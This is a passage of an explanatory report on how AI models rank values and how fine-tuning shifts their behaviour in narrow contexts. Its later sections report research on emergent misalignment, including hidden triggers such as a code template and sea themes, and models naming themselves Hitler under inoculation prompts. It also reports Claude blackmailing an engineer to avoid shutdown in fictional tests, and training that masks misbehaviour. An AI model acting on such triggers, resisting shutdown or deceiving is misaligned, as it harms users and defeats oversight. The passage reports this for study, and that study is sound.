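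Four items would be too few because two classes of four items have seven unknowns, six free scores and one free share, but only six pairs, each giving one equation. With five items there are nine unknowns and ten equations. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and a computer check to prove the five-item case, then extended it to longer lists one item at a time.

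Even so, some of the exceptions are natural cases. Zhang and colleagues describe two mixtures in which every pair has a 50% win rate. The table gives the strengths for one version, in which each mixture is split equally between two classes.

| Mixture | Class | Privacy | Care | Every other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Allied | 2 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Opposed | 1 | 9 | 1/9 | 1 |
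| Opposed | 2 | 1/9 | 9 | 1 |

Privacy and care move up and down the ranking together in the allied mixture, while in the opposed mixture one ranks first when the other ranks last. The two mixtures describe very different models, but both have the same win rates as a model with no preferences.

The two mixtures are easy to tell apart when choices are grouped by conversation. The chance that privacy and care both beat creativity in the same conversation is 41% in the allied mixture and 9% in the opposed one, compared with 25% for an indifferent model.

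Real classes are unlikely to be exact mirror images, but the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the win rates. A mixture close to an exception has win rates close to those of a very different mixture, and a few thousand choices may not be enough to tell the two apart. The theorem also covers only two classes, so it doesn't apply to a language model that ranks values differently in each of seven professional fields.

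Grouping doesn't remove every ambiguity either. Suppose an evaluator asks only about privacy and care, twice in each conversation. If two equally common classes have privacy win rates of 90% and 10%, privacy wins both choices in 41% of conversations and care wins both in another 41%. A mixture in which 60% of conversations have a privacy win rate of 82.7% and the other 40% have a rate of 1.0% produces the same figures. A third choice would distinguish the two mixtures, but only by a small difference: privacy would win all three in 36.5% of conversations under the equal mixture and 33.9% under the unequal one. Groups of only two or three choices are therefore risky even when they are mathematically sufficient.

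### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit to the data used for fitting, because the extra class can be identical to an existing one. The analyst therefore needs a criterion other than this fit to choose the number of classes.

One way to choose the number of classes is to fit mixtures with different numbers of classes to most of the conversations, then compare how well they predict the rest. The held-out data should consist of whole conversations. If the analyst holds out a few choices from every conversation, the remaining choices reveal its likely class, so the test measures how well the mixture completes partly observed conversations rather than how well it describes new ones.

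An information criterion avoids the need for held-out data by charging for each parameter:

criterion = −2 × log-likelihood + c × number of parameters

The preferred mixture is the one with the lowest total. The Akaike criterion (AIC) sets c to 2, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) sets it to the natural logarithm of the sample size. In the six-conversation example, the log-likelihood is −20.8 for the pooled fit, which has one parameter, and −15.9 for the two-class fit, which has three. Two classes are therefore preferred under both criteria, with AIC falling from 43.6 to 37.8 and BIC from 43.4 to 37.2 if the sample size is the number of conversations.

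AIC and BIC can easily give different answers on larger problems. With ten values, each extra class adds ten parameters. Under AIC, a class is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 10. Under BIC, the rise must be more than 32 if the sample is 600 conversations, or 40 if it is 3,000 individual choices. The standard justification for both penalties also does not hold for mixtures, because a class with a share of zero can have any scores without affecting the fit. When the two criteria give different answers, held-out prediction is probably the better guide.

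A low total doesn't prove that the classes are real. If a model's priorities shift slightly with every prompt, a mixture will divide a continuous range into arbitrary classes, and more data will usually support more of them. EM also returns classes when no mixture of consistent orderings could have produced the choices, and detecting this takes a separate test. A useful check is to refit the mixture to random halves of the conversations and see whether the same classes appear in both.

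### What a pooled fit ranks when the context is hidden

If the analyst ignores the classes and fits one list, that list still has a precise meaning. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data used to fit the scores. The paper studies human feedback used to train chatbots, where the hidden context may be who the rater is, but its mathematics applies equally to a language model's choices.

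A pooled Bradley–Terry fit provably orders items by their Borda count, which is an item's average chance of beating the others when the hidden contexts are mixed together. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn uniformly from all pairs. The result holds for the same reason that a pooled order matches the order of win rates when every pair is compared equally often. It still holds if the fit includes a standard penalty on large scores.

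The Borda order can differ from the order of average utility, which depends on how strongly a model prefers one value to another in each context. Suppose 60% of a model's dilemmas come from context A and 40% from context B, and the model always chooses the value with the higher utility.

| Value | Utility in A (60%) | Utility in B (40%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
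| Care | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Creativity | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Privacy has by far the highest average utility, and it beats both care and creativity in 60% of comparisons. Yet care has the higher Borda count, because it beats creativity every time and privacy 40% of the time, for an average of 70% against privacy's 60%. The pooled fit therefore ranks care first and predicts that it will beat privacy about 58% of the time, although it wins only 40% of those comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist even when, in every pair, most choices favor the option with the higher average utility.

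The two orders agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every item. They can differ when a context affects some items more than others, which is what separate rankings are meant to detect. The Borda count tends to underweight extreme utilities, because a value that wins by a huge margin in one context gets no more credit than one that wins narrowly.

This could matter for safety, because a pooled list might rank a value in the middle even though it dominates in a rare context. But average utility requires a common unit for utilities in different contexts, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context. The Borda count is a reasonable summary for someone who only wants to know how often a value wins across a fixed mix of contexts.

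The theorem no longer applies if some pairs appear more often than others. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a cube. A judge picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened, so the actual outcome was the hidden context. Most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions, which made some pairs much more common than others. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. Pooled value rankings from dilemmas that don't balance the pairs, such as those in LitmusValues, may therefore match neither the Borda count nor average utility.

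### Detecting hidden context without finding the classes

Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a simpler way to detect hidden context. Their method gives each item a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. One version uses a normal distribution, which makes it the same Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A large variance may mean that the item's utility depends on something missing from the data. r² is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the items' means, and it measures how much a single list can explain.

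The researchers tested the method on chatbot answers that some raters had compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 when they fitted the helpfulness comparisons alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two sets and hid the criterion, so the method detected the conflict without any labels.

They also tested the consequences on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The ordinary pooled fit scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the fit to harmlessness alone. Another version of the method did so in 13.4% of pairs when they scored each response near the bottom of its range of utilities to penalize disagreement.

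The variances in existing Thurstonian rankings may therefore contain some evidence of hidden context, and anyone with the fitted scales could look for outcomes with unusually large variances. But variance also rises when a model answers inconsistently within a single context. This method can't separate the two causes without grouped choices, and it doesn't show which values rise and fall together.

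### A mixture whose shares depend on the prompt

In the mixtures described so far, every group has the same prior chance of belonging to a class. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let that chance depend on the prompt. Their system models how human raters compare two chatbot responses, a and b, to a prompt x:

P(a beats b | x) = sum over k of w(k | x) × 1 / (1 + exp(r(k, x, b) − r(k, x, a)))

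r(k, x, a) is the score that class k gives to response a for prompt x. A small neural network called a router reads the prompt and sets each class's share of the weight, w(k | x). The router might give most of the weight to a class that rewards humour if the prompt asks for a joke, or to one that rewards accuracy if it asks a medical question.

The researchers kept an existing three-billion-parameter model for scoring responses unchanged and trained one simple scoring formula, or head, for each class. They trained the router at the same time, with a penalty that discouraged it from giving all the weight to one head. Each comparison counts separately in the likelihood, so the system has no groups like those EM used above. It finds the classes by relying on similar prompts having similar shares.

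Shen and colleagues trained on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, in which each response is rated on several qualities, such as verbosity or scientific rigour. They turned the ratings into pairwise choices, mixed the qualities and hid which one had determined each choice. To check whether the heads had specialised, they tested every head on each of the 14 qualities and recorded the best.

The best heads averaged 92.1% accuracy on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for a single pooled score. Some of this advantage comes from picking the best head after seeing the test results, which a system with only one score can't do. A mixture with the same shares for every prompt could also have its best head picked this way, and MiCRo's accuracy was still 5.5% higher on RPR and 1.1% higher on HelpSteer2. Most of the improvement over a single score therefore came from having several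 classes, and a smaller part from the router.

In practice, the system must choose between the heads without seeing the answers. In a second stage, Shen and colleagues added a written description of what the user wanted and retrained the router on 50 examples per quality. For each example, they multiplied each head's current weight by a factor that rises with how well the head predicted the rater's choice, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. At one setting of the method, this is the calculation EM uses to find a group's class probabilities.

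| Training data | Test data | Single score | Mixture with fixed shares | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The largest gain came from training on RPR, whose data especially favoured a mixture. For both RPR and HelpSteer2, the researchers had removed training pairs on which all the qualities agreed, so the remaining data contained more conflict than ordinary feedback does. They did not filter Preference-700K, a large collection from many sources, in this way, and MiCRo trained on it beat a single score by only about one percentage point. The mixture with fixed shares did slightly worse than the single score.

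Shen and colleagues set the number of classes in advance. Accuracy was lower with too few classes but changed little as they added more, so it gives little indication of how many distinct sets of preferences the raters had. One head was sometimes the best for several qualities, so the classes didn't match the labels the researchers had hidden one to one.

### From human raters to a model's own values

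MiCRo describes what people prefer in a chatbot's responses, not what a chatbot chooses when its own values conflict. The rankings from *Utility Engineering*, LitmusValues, PRISM, the five writing tasks and the seven personas came from pooled fits or from contexts that researchers labelled in advance. None of those studies fitted a mixture model, so their results don't show how many distinct rankings a model has or whether a mixture model would find them.

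The five-task study would be a good place to try a mixture model, because its contexts are known. An analyst could bundle the votes from each writing task into small groups, remove the task labels and see whether the model recovered the tasks. It might well fail, because the rankings for different tasks agreed so closely overall. Gilg and colleagues' personas should be much easier to separate, because the assistant's and the evil persona's utilities were nearly unrelated.

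If that pattern held, mixtures would be better at finding unexpected changes of character than at finding small changes in priorities between ordinary tasks. They would also be less reliable for rare contexts. In a set of 600 conversations, a class with a 2% share would contain about 12. With five choices in each, the analyst would have only 60 choices from which to rank ten values. Collecting more conversations of a suspicious kind would help, but the analyst would need some idea of where to look.

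## One ordering, several, or none: a test on moral vignettes

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models' moral choices fit one ordering of values, several, or none. Fitting a mixture model can't answer that question on its own.

The test uses seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people base their moral judgements on. The principles are physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each vignette is one sentence about someone violating one of them. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care). In another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). The model reads two vignettes, labelled 1 and 2, and answers with the number of the one it rates morally worse.

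Wasson and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of the seven principles at six levels of severity, with new vignettes at each level, and presented every pair in both orders. This produced 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in total. They read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer instead of sampling answers repeatedly, so the figures contain no sampling error. They left out Claude because it doesn't provide these probabilities.

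### Three hypotheses

Wasson and colleagues checked each set against three hypotheses:

- Loose single order: there is one ordering of the seven principles that the model follows at least half the time in every pair.
- Strict single order: there is one ordering that the model follows at least 90% of the time in every pair.
- Mixture: the model has several orderings, draws one at random for each choice and follows it without error.

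A model fails the loose test only if its majority choices form a cycle, but a mixture of consistent orderings can produce one. The hypothetical model that ranked privacy, care and creativity differently in news, medicine and fiction would fail the loose test on its pooled choices but pass the mixture test, because three consistent orderings produced those choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic with the same pattern. She always picks the meeting place closest to where she is teaching, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her choices over a term form a cycle.

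### What a mixture can't do

Suppose a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time and B worse than C 90% of the time. If it draws an ordering for each choice, at most 10% of its draws can put B above A, and at most 10% can put C above B. The remaining draws, at least 80%, must have the order A, B, C. The model must therefore judge A worse than C at least 80% of the time. In general, any mixture must satisfy

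P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

If A beats C only 55% of the time, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.55 = 1.25, and no mixture of orderings can produce these choices.

The Bradley–Terry model is subject to the same condition. In the imaginary race described earlier, each draw of arrival times puts all the values in one order, so the model's probabilities come from a particular mixture of orderings. Fang and colleagues describe an equivalent version that adds random noise to each score. The Thurstonian model also produces one order per draw.

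A mixture of Bradley–Terry models first draws a class and then a set of arrival times, so each draw still produces a single order. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) confirms that Bradley–Terry models, Thurstonian models, and any mixture of them belong to this family. A set that fails the mixture test therefore can't come exactly from either kind of model, or from a mixture of either with any number of classes.

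Passing the test is much easier than fitting a single Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the odds of nine to one in each of the first two pairs multiply to 81 to one, so a Bradley–Terry model would require A to beat C 98.8% of the time, while a mixture would require only 80%.

Checking triples is enough for up to five options, but seven options must meet further conditions. Wasson and colleagues therefore listed all 5,040 possible orderings of the seven principles and used a linear program to look for weights on those orderings that would reproduce all 21 probabilities.

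### How many sets passed

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the loose test, 8 the strict test and 13 the mixture test.

| Model | Loose single order (of 12) | Strict single order (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The loose results are far from random. If a coin flip decided the majority choice in each pair, only 0.24% of sets would pass.

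Of the 60 sets, 13 passed both the mixture test and the loose test, 23 passed only the loose test and 24 passed neither. None passed only the mixture test, so none was like the academic's case, in which majority choices form a cycle but a mixture explains them. At most 13 of the sets could come exactly from a Bradley–Terry model.

However, choices can fail the mixture test without being chaotic. Of the sets that passed the strict test, Llama 4's only one and at least two of GPT-5.2's failed the mixture test. This can happen when a model is almost certain about two pairs and slightly less certain about the third. If A beats B and B beats C 99.9% of the time, the test requires A to beat C at least 99.8% of the time, so 95% fails. Because there is no sampling error to allow for, the test counts small inconsistencies like this as failures, just like large ones.

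### Reversing the two situations

A model that weighs two violations should reach the same verdict whichever one it reads first. But reversing the order of presentation changed the model's ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of the 30 comparisons (five models at six levels of severity). In two of the other four, the model produced the same cycle both times. Only GPT-5.2, at levels 3 and 4, gave the same full ranking in both orders.

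Some of these changes were tiny and others were almost complete reversals, as the Spearman correlations between the two rankings show.

| Model and severity level | Worst violation, original order | Worst violation, reversed order | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, level 1 | Liberty | Liberty | 0.96 |
| Grok, level 1 | Liberty | Loyalty | −0.96 |
| Gemini, level 5 | Physical care | Loyalty | −0.96 |
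| Llama 4, level 5 | Sanctity | Loyalty | −0.96 |

A ranking can reverse like this only if the model picks the same label in both presentations of nearly every pair, regardless of which violation has that label. This habit could look like a consistent set of values. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same order, a model that always answered "1" would rank them in that order and pass all three tests.

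Grok's most orderly set, level 1 with the presentation reversed, is a similar reason for caution. Grok passed all three tests in that set, ranking the ambassador's joke as the worst violation and a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the least bad. In the original presentation, it ranked those two in the opposite order.

Some apparent effects of context may therefore come from the order of the options. A study that always lists privacy first in its healthcare dilemmas and second in its defence dilemmas could find a difference caused by the order and not the subject. Presenting every pair in both orders, as Trhlik and colleagues did for their five writing tasks, largely prevents this.

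GPT-5.2 ranked sanctity fifth or sixth at level 1 but first at level 3, whichever situation was presented first. This shift fits a model with a different ordering in each context. But the sanctity vignette at level 1 is about a drunk man propositioning people in a bar, while the one at level 3 is about a woman being intimate with a dead loved one. Each set uses only one vignette per principle, so GPT-5.2 may have judged the second act to be worse without giving sanctity more weight.

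### Rankings that appear after averaging

Wasson and colleagues then combined the data, as most studies do. For each model and pair of principles, they averaged the 12 probabilities from the six levels and two presentations. Four of the five models now passed both the loose test and the mixture test, though none passed the strict one. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, although it had failed that test in all 12 sets.

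The four models' averaged rankings were almost the same. GPT-5.2 and Gemini shared the order physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty. DeepSeek's ranking differed from this by one swap of adjacent values, and Grok's by two.

Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, and report that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, and also of Gemini. But in their detailed results, GPT-5.2 produces exactly its averaged ranking at level 4, in both presentations.

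Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. The average of two mixtures is another mixture, so sets of results that pass separately still pass when averaged. Sets that fail separately can also pass when averaged. Suppose that in one presentation A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 55%, and that reversing the presentation changes these figures to 10%, 10% and 45%. Both sets fail, but the averages are all 50%, which is exactly what an equal mixture of an ordering and its reverse would produce.

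Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found signs of the same problem when they tested 20 open models on choices between gambles. They averaged the two presentation orders before testing, and the models passed the mixture test in an average of 25.2 of 30 conditions at a low temperature setting and 28.1 at the highest. They attribute the rise to the higher temperature pushing probabilities towards 50%, since an even split between every pair of options always passes.

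If pooled choices pass the test, some mixture of orderings could reproduce the win rates, but this is weak evidence that the model follows a consistent ordering in any context.

Averaging can also remove a single order that is present in individual sets. Four of Llama 4's 12 sets passed the loose test, but its averaged choices contained 11 three-way cycles, more than twice as many as any one set.

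Still, the averaged rankings probably aren't arbitrary. People had rated how wrong each vignette was on a five-point scale. Averaged over the six levels, their ratings are 3.15 for physical care, 3.13 for sanctity, 3.00 for emotional care, 2.97 for fairness, 2.65 for liberty, 2.50 for authority and 2.10 for loyalty. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini has the same order, except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. Averaging may have cancelled out much of the position bias and revealed that the models, like people, judge some of these vignettes to be worse than others. But the averages can't show whether the models care more about the principle of physical care or whether its vignettes were more severe.

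Combining the two presentations is a standard way to remove position bias, but combining severity levels mixes different vignettes. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their results don't show which step created the orderly rankings. Averaging only the two presentations, then testing each severity level separately, would show which step did.

The same issue complicates comparisons with people. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both the loose single-order model and the mixture model, while the strict model did poorly. Wasson and colleagues cite that paper as an example of combining responses across items, so the AI models' averaged results are the closer comparison, and most of those passed too.

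### Answers without reasoning

All five models answered without reasoning, because Wasson and colleagues couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. A model that reasons first might detect that it is choosing by position, or might reach a different verdict. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens followed the axioms of rational choice substantially better, including the rule against cycles. The low pass rates may therefore not apply to the reasoning models that people now use for difficult decisions.

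Asking questions separately may also make a model look more orderly than it would be in a long conversation. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices, the average number of passes on the mixture test fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30. The result also depended heavily on the sequence of questions, with Llama 2 13B passing in anywhere from none to all 30 conditions. These models are small or old, but the result suggests that a model's earlier answers can themselves act as context.

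### Useful models that fail the test

A model of choices can predict well without being exactly right. In the example that failed the mixture test, the closest mixture is within about eight percentage points of every probability.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Closest mixture of orderings | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| Best-fitting Bradley–Terry model | 66% | 66% | 79% |

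The Bradley–Terry model is off by about 24 points for every pair, but it correctly predicts which value is preferred each time. It would be good enough for ranking the values, though not for estimating how strongly the AI model prefers one to another.

Mixtures often come much closer than this on real data. In *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests*, Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues (2022) fitted mixtures of orderings to tables of pairwise win rates from earlier research. Some fits were exact, and even the worst had an average error of only about a tenth of a percentage point. Even a single ordering can help when preferences contain cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found cycles in the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers. Comparing every pair of graded models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results still gave more reliable rankings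 than comparing each graded model with a single baseline.

The 47 failures on the mixture test therefore don't measure how much accuracy a developer would lose by using a pooled ranking or a mixture. The distance from each set to its nearest mixture would be more informative, and anyone can calculate it from the probabilities Wasson and colleagues published for all 60 sets.

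## Training that changes behaviour only in some contexts

The comparisons so far looked at one version of a model at a time. Drift between versions can be confined to one context only if training changes the model's choices there and leaves them much the same elsewhere. Experiments with fine-tuning, where researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, show that this can happen. It can happen by accident, or when a developer tries to correct a fault and the correction works only on prompts that resemble the training examples.

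### Poisonous fish recipes

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's character that follows training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

Developers can suppress the effect by diluting the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether dilution removes the misbehaviour or only hides it. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish and no others. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

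They tested the resulting models with eight questions unrelated to poison. Each question had an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea, and they collected 100 answers to each version. The ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers at any mixture. Zero out of 800 answers puts the true rate below about 0.4%. Some of the sea-themed versions did produce misaligned answers, as these figures for GPT-4o with 20% poisonous recipes show.

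| Ordinary question | Misaligned | Sea-themed question | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | How to make one in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | Historical guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

Dubiński and colleagues chose these three questions from the eight, so these three may overstate the average effect. The model also kept its original accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer who ran only the standard questions and TruthfulQA would have found nothing wrong.

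### Insecure code and a Python template

The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples looked nothing alike. Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They then asked the same standard questions with and without a coding prompt, a system message that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

| Model | No coding prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
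|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the change. Even fine-tuning on a mix with 5% insecure code led to some misaligned answers when the prompt used the template.

The average rate of misaligned answers rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some individual questions doesn't. For example, when Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate rose and then fell as they added more insecure code. They trained six models at each of three key mixtures to check that this wasn't noise. A developer who halves the amount of bad data therefore can't assume that every kind of bad answer will become rarer.

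They also trained on the insecure code first and on ordinary chat afterwards, as a developer might to repair a damaged model. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, compared with 22.3% after mixing. Later training came close to a full repair in this experiment, but the rate was still about ten times the rate without the coding prompt, and the effect appeared mostly on two of the eight questions.

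A more realistic case, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, was less encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

### Triggers that nobody would think to label

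Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make bad behaviour more likely everywhere and, separately, more likely when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Ordinary chat examples counteract the general change, but few of them look like coding tasks, so they do little to correct the model's behaviour on prompts that do. This account fits the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled the coding tasks.

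With the template in place, the model misbehaves on questions about money, wishes and history, not just code, so a set of rankings split by subject could miss the problem. PRISM's seven professional fields, for example, would not separate prompts that ask for a Python string from prompts that don't. A mixture model could find this context only if some of the evaluation prompts contained the template.

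Triggers can also be very hard to guess. Inoculation prompting, a popular remedy for emergent misalignment, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user requested. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset that mixed 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When a test question asked for that format, models trained on the data without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers.

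The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the format later appeared without the instruction, seven of the models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. When the instruction was back in the prompt, nearly all answers named Hitler. A substantial share also did when the prompt contained the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

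The triggers also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never named Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A list of risky contexts from one release may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even if the developer repeats the same training.

These experiments used small fine-tuning runs, and released models may show weaker effects. In another test, models learned to answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt. When that prompt was used again after training, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Commercial training often uses both the model's own answers and written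 reasoning, but neither eliminated the effect in these tests.

### Harm that stays within one subject

Training can also change a model's behaviour only on a particular subject. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, using sets of about 1,000 examples that were all acceptable in their own context. One set recommended choosing animals by sex, which is normal in farming. Another recommended keeping and sharing research data, and a third described dangerous feats, such as animals jumping from cliffs.

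They fine-tuned four small open models on one set at a time, then tested them on matching questions about people: equal treatment of men and women, the privacy of app users, and physical safety. A judge model rated the answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Llama 3 8B.

| Test questions | Before training | After animal breeding | After research data | After dangerous feats |
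|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4 | 51.1 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 2.2 | 7.6 | 28.2 | 7.3 |
| Physical safety | 20.9 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| Standard emergent-misalignment questions | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The largest increases are in the matching subjects and barely show up on the standard questions. Training also affected answers on other subjects. Privacy answers became somewhat worse after training on the other two sets, while physical-safety answers improved after training on animal breeding or research data. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, training on dangerous feats raised the privacy rate from 2.4% to 13.0%. The effect spread less in the two Qwen models, where no rate outside the matching subject rose by more than four percentage points.

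Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similarities between questions. "What should I do with this data?" has much the same form whether the data come from a laboratory or an app, and the models represent the two questions similarly. Fine-tuning that changes the response to one therefore changes the other too. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases, which supports their explanation.

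The remedy that worked for privacy was just as specific. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good examples about privacy returned the rate to its starting level. The developer has to know which subject needs those 50 examples, and a general test does not show this.

The test questions were written to mirror the training examples, and a second model made them harder, so ordinary users would probably see much lower rates than 51%. But Bakman and colleagues also found the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset, from which they picked 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these raised the rate of unfair answers about groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid, more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

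Testing each subject separately would be a good way to catch this kind of drift, as long as the tests covered the affected subject. It would help much less with the Python template, which affects answers on many subjects.

### The same overall rate, different behaviours

A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and toxic content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models, and excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data.

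Some behaviours were already common before training and had less room to increase. The researchers therefore measured each change as a share of the room that was left:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 50% to 75% and a rise in toxic content from 0% to 50% both count as 0.5.

They compared these profiles with the usual single rate from Betley's eight questions. The single rate was a good measure of the overall size of the change, correlating at 0.84 with the average across behaviours, but it was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, the largest difference between the two models on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the same model was retested on a different sample of questions.

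Deception was the most common source of large disagreements. In one case, training on misaligned mathematics data raised deception by 0.31 on average, although the single rate was zero. The researchers trained each of the 104 models only once, so some of these differences might not reappear in a second run.

EMERGE separates results by behaviour but not by context. It shows that two models with the same total can differ in what they do wrong, but not whether, for example, one of them deceives users only when it gives medical advice. To detect drift confined to some contexts, an evaluator would need to measure each behaviour in several contexts.

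### Corrections that fix the test

Training can also improve behaviour in only some contexts. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety examples were ordinary chats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this was enough for chat but not for work with software tools. In fictional tests where it could act on its own, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the story called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name, so some of the safety training seems to have applied to a character and not to the model in general.

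Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI did the right thing in dilemmas like those in the test. This reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

Training on cases like the blackmail test made misbehaviour harder to detect but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them.

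Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that investigating unwanted behaviour often depends on working out which features of the context drove a model's decision.

### Training that carries over

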